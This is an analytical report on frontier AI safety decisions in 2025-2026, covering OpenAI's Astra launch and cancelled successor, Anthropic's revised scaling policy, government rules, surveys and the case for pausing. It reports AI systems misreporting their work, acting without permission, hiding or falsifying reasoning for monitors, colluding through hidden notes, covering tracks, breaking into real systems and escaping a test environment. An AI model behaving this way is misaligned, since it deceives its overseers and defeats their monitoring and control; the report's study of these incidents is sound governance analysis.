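Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor. However, at its two highest reasoning settings, Astra mentioned in 41% and 51% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

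### Did the framework work?

There is a good case that safety assurance kept pace here. OpenAI noticed a dangerous ability before release, told the public and the government, and held up valuable training at what it called "great cost". It then launched with stronger safeguards. OpenAI had been strengthening its defences against hacking since February, when it released its first model at the High level, so it had prepared for longer than the four weeks might suggest. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety work.

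Critics think four weeks was not enough to establish assurance. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* reported that many experts believed OpenAI had not adequately tested Astra's reasoning and monitoring. At least one of the experts it consulted worked for a security vendor, which has a commercial interest in the danger. A more detailed commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, mostly accepted OpenAI's main claims about the model, including the critical rating. But it doubted OpenAI's claim that "recurrent depth", a new technique in the model, was not the main reason Astra had become harder to monitor. Recurrent depth generally means passing information through the same layers of a network several times, which lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down.

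The critics' case is stronger on the risk of Astra acting on its own than on the risk of misuse. Testers can attack a safeguard against misuse, record how long it holds and repeat the attack after a repair, so a few weeks of hard work can produce useful evidence. More weeks of the same alignment tests would have added little, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. But a delay would have let the AI Security Institute finish its work on monitoring, and OpenAI chose to launch without those results.

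OpenAI holds documents that could settle much of this. The system card only summarizes the internal Safeguards Report on which management based its decision. OpenAI withheld the rest partly because it could help attackers. The full report might show whether the company had set a pass mark before it saw the results, and how Astra's safeguards performed when testers attacked them again after the repairs. Records of the Safety Advisory Group's discussions would show whether anyone asked for more time. If the launch plans from July already set a date in early September, the warning caused little or no delay, and the tests may have had to fit the schedule.

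The monitoring records since launch could show how often the monitor stopped Astra, how many of the alerts were genuine and how often a customer noticed a problem before the monitor did. A good record over hundreds of millions of tasks would be better evidence of Astra's safety than anything OpenAI had in September. It would not show that the decision to launch was justified at the time, since a developer can take a bad risk and be lucky.

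A trusted outsider could examine these documents in confidence, as METR did at Anthropic, and publish a judgement. The documents might still fall short of a full safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published less than four weeks after Astra, called safety cases an aspiration the company was still working towards.

### The version that OpenAI cancelled

On the same day, 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had aimed for an October launch. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the new version was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't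 done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

This is the clearest case of a safety concern holding back a finished model. The evidence was enough because OpenAI's tests had found a fault and the company could compare the model with one already on sale. The first Astra's test results looked better than its predecessor's, and the doubt was about how much they proved. A developer that holds back a model only when it finds a fault will release one whose faults its tests can't detect.

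Cancelling GPT-6.1 also cost OpenAI less than withholding Astra altogether would have, because it could keep selling the existing version. By mid-November, Epoch AI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the cancellation. Fazl Barez of Oxford University wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it strange that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

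### Safeguards before proof of danger

Anthropic had faced a similar doubt in May 2025. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or other weapon, though it had been able to rule this out for earlier models. Anthropic had not shown that the model could give such help, but it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it would apply the stricter safeguards anyway. These included automatic filters that block dangerous answers about weapons and more than 100 security measures, some of them to stop thieves from copying the model's weights.

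In the formula U = *c* × *s*, this means treating *c* as 100% and relying on a low *s*. Anthropic could both launch the model and take the precaution because it had defined the Level 3 standard in advance and had been preparing to meet it. OpenAI had no such standard ready for Astra's level. As a similar precaution, though, it treats Astra as High in biology, while noting that further laboratory studies might change the rating.

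The precaution protects people only as well as the safeguards work. It also makes the decision depend less on capability tests, which helps when the tests are inconclusive. However, a developer could apply the prepared safeguards to a model that is too capable for them. Anthropic therefore also had to judge that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, which it did by ruling out more dangerous abilities.

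### Fewer users

A developer can also release a dangerous model to fewer people. Axios reported that Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, in June 2026. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, called that release "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic's later split between Mythos and Fable works the same way. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared Astra's staggered launch to Anthropic's approach.

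As a made-up example, suppose that one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack. A model with ten million users would have about 100 such attackers, while a restricted programme with 50,000 users would have about a 60% chance of including none, and vetting should improve those odds. Restricting access can therefore reduce the danger quickly even when nobody fully understands the model. It also gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool.

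The restriction offers less protection against a model that acts on its own, because a vetted security company may give the model the access that makes a mistake dangerous. It also keeps a useful tool from people who can't easily prove they are trustworthy, such as volunteers who maintain free software. The delay it provides lasts only until someone releases an equally capable model without restrictions.

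Companies do not always choose these limits alone. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and customers needed government clearance to use it (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Because the government requested this restriction, it is weak evidence that OpenAI would have held back unprompted.

Not every developer thought it had to slow down. In mid-August, while OpenAI's largest training run was on hold, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

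### Taking the ability out

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

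Moonshot's filtering lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points and doubled the number of tasks it failed. But the model still beat its predecessor by 48 points, more than four fifths of the 57.5-point lead it would have had without filtering. General skill at programming and reasoning probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement, and a developer can't remove that skill without ruining the product.

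Removing dangerous material from the training data matters more for Moonshot than it would for OpenAI or Anthropic, because Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so filters and vetting have little effect. An ability the model never learned is harder to obtain than one it refuses to use, but an attacker with the weights can still train the model on the missing material. Davidson and colleagues found that such training often costs less than 1% as much as the original training. The 81% is therefore a lower bound on what a determined user could get from the model.

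### Stronger models that stay inside

By November, the debate had shifted from when to release the newest models to whether to release them at all. Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be made public safely. According to the sources, these models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for their monitors.

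Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Employees told Axios they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

The companies' own statements were much narrower. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither statement, as Axios quoted it, confirmed that any model had proved impossible to control.

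Public evidence supports the sources' claim that stronger internal models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI has acknowledged that a then-unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July break-in. The sources' claims about hidden reasoning fit the trend that OpenAI measured in Astra, but outsiders can't check them without test results from the newer models.

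If the sources are right, companies are holding back releases because of doubts about safety, but they continue to train and use the models themselves. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the July break-in happened without any release. Holding back a model is also not always a sign of caution, since it may be unfinished or too expensive to run for millions of customers.

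## Whether accepted risk has risen with adoption

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. A change like this does not by itself show that a developer has become willing to accept more risk, because the company may have found that the old limit addressed the wrong danger. Events before the change can help show which explanation is right.

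A change to a limit counts as learning if new evidence about the risk preceded and supported it. It counts as accommodation if only competition, dependence or demand had changed. A limit can also change because its definition was so poor that nobody could tell whether a model had crossed it.

Evidence that a model is more dangerous than expected can justify a tighter limit, but not a looser one. A developer that relaxes a limit because a safeguard is too expensive is accommodating, since the expense doesn't change the size of the danger. The test only helps explain why the limit moved. Relaxing it may still be right, because a large enough benefit can justify more risk, as in Jones's model.

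Developers rarely state T, the highest risk they will tolerate, so it usually can't be compared directly from year to year. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies had put a number on the risk they would accept or specified the abilities that would make them pause. The evidence therefore has to come from the rules companies use in place of T, which link abilities to safeguards and say what a company will do if the safeguards aren't ready.

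### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models grew faster than its ability to meet the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

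Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk from its own models acceptable, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom". It allowed for an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, and said it would consult governments before using this exception.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made the exception much wider. It now applied if any developer passed or came close to a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because the "incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

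Whether the increase is small depends on how much the companies' risks overlap. Suppose a rival's model carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic's model alone would carry 2%. If the only danger comes from attackers who could use either model equally well, Anthropic's release adds almost nothing. But if each model might independently cause a disaster by acting on its own, the total rises from 10% to 11.8%, which is nearly the full 2% added. Five companies that each excuse an independent 2% risk this way create a total risk of 9.6%. The argument that the increase is small therefore works better for misuse than for models that act against their developers, but Anthropic did not restrict the clause to misuse.

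Anthropic gave no evidence that the models were less dangerous than it had thought in 2023. It justified the clause by what rivals might do, so the clause counts as accommodation, although it would take effect only if a rival behaved badly.

Other changes in the second version had more to do with measurement. Anthropic had planned for its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below a threshold in effective computing, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It replaced this buffer with informal estimates, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also extended the interval between full tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had rushed its testers. Anthropic changed these limits because they were badly defined or impractical, but it could have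 responded to the uncertainty about the buffer by making it larger.

In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its Level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to get it through a jailbreak available to many users than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic cited no new finding and made the change in the same month that it first put Level 3 into effect.

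### What replaced the promise

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy that February. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the same tests could not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. RAND researchers had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

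These reasons reflected a collective-action problem, in which each party would gain if all held back but would lose by holding back alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive, speaking to *TIME*, asked why the company should make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

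In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, for example, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. For that stage, Anthropic itself plans to do security research, keep detailed records of its AI development, check its models' behaviour and improve its attacks on its own safeguards. It says the industry-wide measures are necessary to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, but it does not promise to take them alone.

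Anthropic kept its existing Level 3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. It also promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It promised to do the same if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their safeguards. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a release.

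These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pause would also set Anthropic back most in such a race, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a short lead makes a race dangerous. Under the second version, Anthropic would have started with strict safeguards and might have relaxed them if a competitor was careless. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors are careful or far behind.

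In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's public models and any internal models it judges significantly more dangerous, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and the independent trust that elects most of the board must both approve the report. Version 3.0 required an outside review only when a report covered highly capable models and left out information a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic can also commission a review voluntarily, and METR's critical review in October shows how useful an outside review can be.

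Anthropic's biological tests gave it less reason for confidence than before, which on its own would have supported keeping the promise or making it stricter. The arguments for dropping it were competition, politics and cost, so the change counts as accommodation under the test. However, the change affects safeguards for future models, and Anthropic did not weaken the protections it already had.

### Was it better to be honest?

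Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their view of the rewrite softened as they studied it. They had been most worried about the promise that the rewrite dropped. Breaking that promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and keeping it would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. If Anthropic instead admits to an unacceptable level of risk in a Risk Report and then defends a release, that will not have the same effect.

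Williams and Freund nevertheless preferred the rewrite to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it expected to fall behind. It could also have kept the promise and used the competitor clause to avoid pausing, but that would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. The old policy also discouraged candour, because declaring a threshold crossed would have meant expensive safeguards or a pause. They thought it better to drop a commitment openly than to keep one that the company would not follow.

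This argument defends Anthropic's honesty well but its limit poorly. Williams and Freund already thought that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the company was always willing to bear more risk than its 2023 policy implied, and the rewrite did more to reveal its T than to raise it. People who had relied on the promise still lost something, because they had judged the company by a limit it probably would not have kept.

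Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They worry that other companies will copy the looser commitments but not the new reports. If the problem really is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Whether it does so would also test its explanation, because a company that regrets having to loosen its limits should welcome a law that lets it tighten them without falling behind competitors.

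### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the point at which AI research by AI becomes dangerous. Under its 2024 definition, a model would cross the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or if it caused two years' worth of normal progress to happen in one. Anthropic split these into two thresholds in March 2025. If a model crossed the lower one, the entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing their own goals.

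On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. Anthropic still had to report on the risk of sabotage by each new frontier model, as it had already promised, but it avoided a duty to show that it had made the risk acceptable.

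The remaining threshold was still unclear. In April, Anthropic specified that AI's abilities had to improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), issued in July, specified that the pace had to be double the fastest that people had sustained without much help from AI. Suppose that this earlier pace was ninefold a year, and that progress would now slow to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI is then doubling the current pace, because two years of threefold improvement also multiply to ninefold, but this does not cross the threshold. To cross it, AI would have to improve about 81-fold a year, which is two years of progress at the earlier pace.

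Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress may stay steady. That reasoning fits the threshold's purpose, but a company whose AI does most of its research already depends on that AI behaving well, even if the pace of progress never changes. Anthropic covers this danger separately, under misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and its own plan there is mainly to describe the risk in its reports.

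METR estimates that abilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That estimate is already close to the threshold, so the wording could soon matter. Under version 3.4, models would also cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, a far more demanding requirement than replacing one beginner.

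Part of this history is explained by poor definition, since Anthropic has had to clarify the same threshold twice in five months. But that does not explain why the main changes all made the threshold harder to cross, or why the lower threshold disappeared just as a model approached it. By contrast, when Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May, it made the threshold harder to cross in one respect and easier in another. The model now has to substitute for scarce experts, not just help a team significantly. But the threshold now covers weapons that could do about as much harm as COVID-19, while the earlier text required far more harm.

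Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as an ability under active assessment. Version 3.0 left them out without explanation, and they were still missing in July. Williams and Freund guessed that Anthropic had come to think a catastrophe caused by hacking was unlikely. That summer, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

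Some of the revisions since February have tightened oversight. In April, Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But in July, it stopped guaranteeing that all employees with regular clearance could see the full reports and instead guaranteed access to at least 200 people, citing the sensitivity of some of the information. It also now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that its promises do not cover, so outsiders could not say it had broken its word if it continued.

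### OpenAI loosens, then tightens

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company previously would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the revised framework, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

The change for high-risk models is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI's 2023 rules scored a model's risk after taking safeguards into account, so a model with dangerous abilities and good safeguards could have passed under either version. The competitor clause did loosen the rules, in response to competition. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk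 of severe harm. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its published case relied on the model's safeguards, not on this clause.

OpenAI also stopped covering political manipulation in the framework, relying instead on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used its models. A year later, in May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four kinds of risk, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The EU's code of practice lists the same four, so regulators had restored a category that OpenAI had removed from its own rules.

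In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds and most of the text dated from 2023. It was also strengthening monitoring, introducing security and alignment safeguards earlier in development, and using more computing power to study how its models reason. OpenAI told reporters that these measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. But the tightening counts as learning, because it followed both the breach and the warning about Astra, which were evidence of greater danger.

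The test cannot yet show whether the rewritten framework will be stricter. OpenAI could make the safeguards it chose for Astra the framework's standard for every critical model. The limit would then match what OpenAI had already accepted, much as O-ring damage on one shuttle launch became the standard for the next in Vaughan's account. A standard that Astra would have failed in some respect would be better evidence that OpenAI had learned from Astra.

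### Governments pull both ways

The US Defense Department has been more open than any developer about accepting risk to move faster. In its January 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, it argued that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfect alignment. It also counted testing and certification among the obstacles that officials should remove.

This is accommodation, because the argument rests on rivalry rather than on evidence that the models had become more trustworthy. A military can reasonably accept equipment that sometimes fails if the alternative is to lose a war. But the same argument would justify almost any level of risk unless someone estimates how much a few more weeks of testing would weaken the military's position. Soldiers and civilians near the fighting would also bear much of the danger without having a say in the decision.

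The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due to apply from August 2026. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it allowed until December 2027 for most of these uses. It said the delay was needed because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. Without those standards, companies would not know how to comply, and the rules would protect few people. However, the Commission proposed the delay as part of a package meant to reduce the burden on European business, so competition mattered as well. The postponed rules are separate from the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

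American states have moved in the opposite direction. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

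None of these laws sets a maximum level of risk, but they make it harder for a developer to change its own limit quietly. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can then judge whether the company made the change because it learned more about the risk or because it became willing to accept more of it. The penalties are a weaker deterrent. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

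| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic drops its sixfold buffer | Looser | Nobody could measure it reliably | Bad definition |
| October 2024 | Anthropic widens its competitor exception | Looser | Its own added risk would be small | Accommodation |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a competitor clause | Looser | A rival may release a similar model | Accommodation |
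| May 2025 | Anthropic leaves some insiders out of its security standard | Looser | Jailbreaks are a likelier route | Unclear, no new evidence cited |
| November 2025 | European Commission proposes delaying high-risk duties | Looser | Standards are not ready | Bad definition, with some accommodation |
| January 2026 | Pentagon accepts imperfect alignment | Looser | Slowness is the greater danger | Accommodation |
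| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Looser | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Accommodation |
| February to July 2026 | Anthropic redefines its AI research threshold | Mostly looser | The threshold was hard to define | Bad definition, with suspicious timing |
| August 2026 | OpenAI strengthens safeguards and starts a rewrite | Tighter | Models are reaching critical thresholds | Learning |
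| 2026 to 2028 | Three US states require disclosure or audits | Tighter | Developers should show how they manage risk | No limit set |

These cases are not a random sample, and counting them would give a small footnote the same weight as a broken promise. But no limit in the table was loosened after evidence that the danger was smaller than those who set it had thought. The clearest case of a developer tightening a limit came after two alarming events.

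The table also counts against part of the prediction that acceptable risk rises with adoption. The prediction assumed that hospitals and businesses that could no longer do without AI would tolerate more danger to keep it. Anthropic and OpenAI justified looser limits by pointing to competitors, not to customers who had come to rely on their models. A race among developers could have produced the same changes even if few people used AI.

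### More users, but not less worry

If adoption made people more tolerant of AI's risks, worry should fall as use spreads. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 50% were more concerned, compared with 37% in 2021 and 52% in 2023.

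Most of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when few people had used a chatbot. From 2023 to 2025, the share of adults who had tried ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34% in Pew's surveys, while concern fell by only two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Evidence from 17 countries gives the prediction less support. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) compared attitudes there with those just before ChatGPT's release in 2022. People had become more worried about AI and less willing to trust it, even though many more of them used it.

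Surveys like these cannot show whether using AI changes people's attitudes or whether their attitudes affect who uses it. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 54 are worried about AI. At first only 20 people use it, and 6 of them are worried (30%), compared with 48 of the 80 non-users (60%). Another 40 people then start using it, including 20 who are worried. Now 26 of the 60 users are worried (43%), as are 28 of the 40 non-users (70%). The worried share has risen in both groups, although nobody has changed their mind. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to follow the same people as they start using AI, or give access to some people at random and compare them with the rest.

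Questions about concern also don't measure how much risk people would accept. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI because of jobs or schoolwork and have no view about biological weapons. A 2025 survey of about 3,100 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, came closer by asking about a trade-off, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. This gives little support to developers who treat rising sales as public consent to more risk. However, it was a single survey, and respondents did not have to give up any product they used.

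All these surveys predate Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. In the 1970s, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people how much safer each technology would have to become to be acceptable. Researchers could ask one group of people that question about AI every year, along with how much they use it and how easily they could stop. The results would show more directly whether people accept more risk as they come to depend on AI.

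## Whether delay reduces the danger, and whether developers can delay together

Holding a model back gives safety researchers time to study it, but according to one argument, delay lets risk build up instead of reducing it. Chips and training methods usually keep improving during the wait, and the developer can use all those improvements at once when the wait ends. It may then release a much more dangerous model to people who have had no experience with intermediate models.

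### When a pause makes the next release worse

The argument assumes that computing power and better methods keep accumulating during the pause, that the pause ends suddenly, and that safety work gains little from the time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe how this could happen. Developers who agreed not to train stronger models would still have a reason to look for better training methods to use later. Someone could leak or steal those methods. A company that broke the agreement, or waited for others to relax it, could quickly return close to the old trend. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang, but "stored progress" avoids confusion with undiscovered abilities.

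An invented example shows how much each assumption matters. Suppose better chips and methods allow three more doublings of effective computing each year. When new models come out regularly, safety researchers learn enough each year to provide assurance for two more doublings. Capability and assurance start at the same level. Under steady growth, developers release a model one doubling stronger every four months. Under a pause, they release nothing until month 12. The table shows where capability and assurance stand in month 12, measured in doublings.

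| Case | Capability released | Largest single jump | Covered by assurance | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pause, and safety work slows | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pause, and safety work continues as usual | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pause, and safety work speeds up | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pause, safety work slows, but so does stored progress | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pause, safety work slows, but models return one doubling at a time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

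The pause leaves a larger shortfall than steady growth only in the second row, where all three assumptions hold. The assumption about safety work determines that result. If all the progress accumulates and arrives at once, capability in month 12 is the same with or without the pause, so the shortfall depends only on how much researchers have learned.

The shortfall in the third row is no larger than under steady growth, but the two cases differ in ways it doesn't measure. In the third row, people face an eightfold jump without having encountered the models in between, but they have also had a year without any new danger from stronger models.

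In the last row, keeping the shortfall at zero after month 12 would mean releasing only two doublings a year while chips and methods allowed three. Developers' stored progress would start at two doublings and grow by one each year, giving them a growing temptation to break the agreement that the row does not show.

### What developers could do with the time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, challenges the assumption that safety work gains little from delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive, cheat or hack in ways that would teach researchers much about later systems. He thinks today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

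If he is right, a pause now would resemble the fourth row more than the second. But today's models may not have the most serious problems of later models, just as the models of 2023 did not have the most serious problems of today's. In that case, researchers would learn a lot at first and less and less as the pause went on, which favours several short delays over one long one.

People can also keep learning to use existing models during a pause in new ones. Hospitals, companies and regulators are still working out how to use the models already on sale. They could narrow the adoption gap while developers waited, but they would get no practice with abilities that no released model has.

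Catching up may also take longer than the example assumes. *Are we in an AI overhang?* estimated in 2020 that the chips needed to train GPT-3 over a year amounted to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. If several companies had each attempted a project 100 times larger, they could have exhausted the supply. The post also predicted that connecting 500,000 chips would be a very different problem from connecting 500. A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* pointed out that the relevant amount of hardware is what a developer could use if it wanted to, not the total in the world.

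This reply is weaker for a short pause today, because developers have already committed to buying huge amounts of computing power and the chips would keep arriving. Developers could use those chips to serve customers or do safety research, but Larsen and colleagues note that a company can just as easily switch computing power back to building stronger models. But during a pause of several years, buyers with idle chips would probably order fewer new ones.

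Larsen and colleagues still favour slowing down. They argue that progress stored up during a delay makes the delay harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. If developers lift the limit gradually, or never lift it, the sudden jump in capabilities may not happen.

### Holding back training, internal use or release

Developers can delay a model at three points, and each delay protects against different dangers. Delaying public release keeps the model from attackers who would use it as customers, but the company may still use it internally. Delaying internal use as well stops the model from doing the company's work, including research on its successor, but testers must still run it and thieves could still copy it. Only delaying training prevents the new abilities from existing, but safety researchers then have no new model to study.

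Some stored progress already consists of finished models. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that public release was "just no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported. He expected a capable model with bad aims to cause harm during training or internal testing.

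Events that summer supported Hobbhahn. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reported for *Fortune* that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring also failed to flag the agents' activity, although they had been passing notes to one another for months. Anthropic said its models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. In September, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had escaped a secure test environment, and it paused training for the second time in three months.

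Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought missing safeguards might have contributed to some of the incidents, but did not name one. He called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning.

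Testers sometimes have good reason to turn off a model's safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking would prevent them from finding out how well the model can hack. This does not explain why the companies ran such tests without adequate monitoring, since they can monitor a model without making it refuse the task.

Hobbhahn's claim goes too far if it covers misuse. Terrorists gain nothing from a model they cannot access, so withholding release still protects against misuse. It protects much less against a model that acts on its own, and may increase that danger if the company uses the unreleased model to build a stronger one while outsiders know little about either.

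### Amodei's plans for testing and pacing

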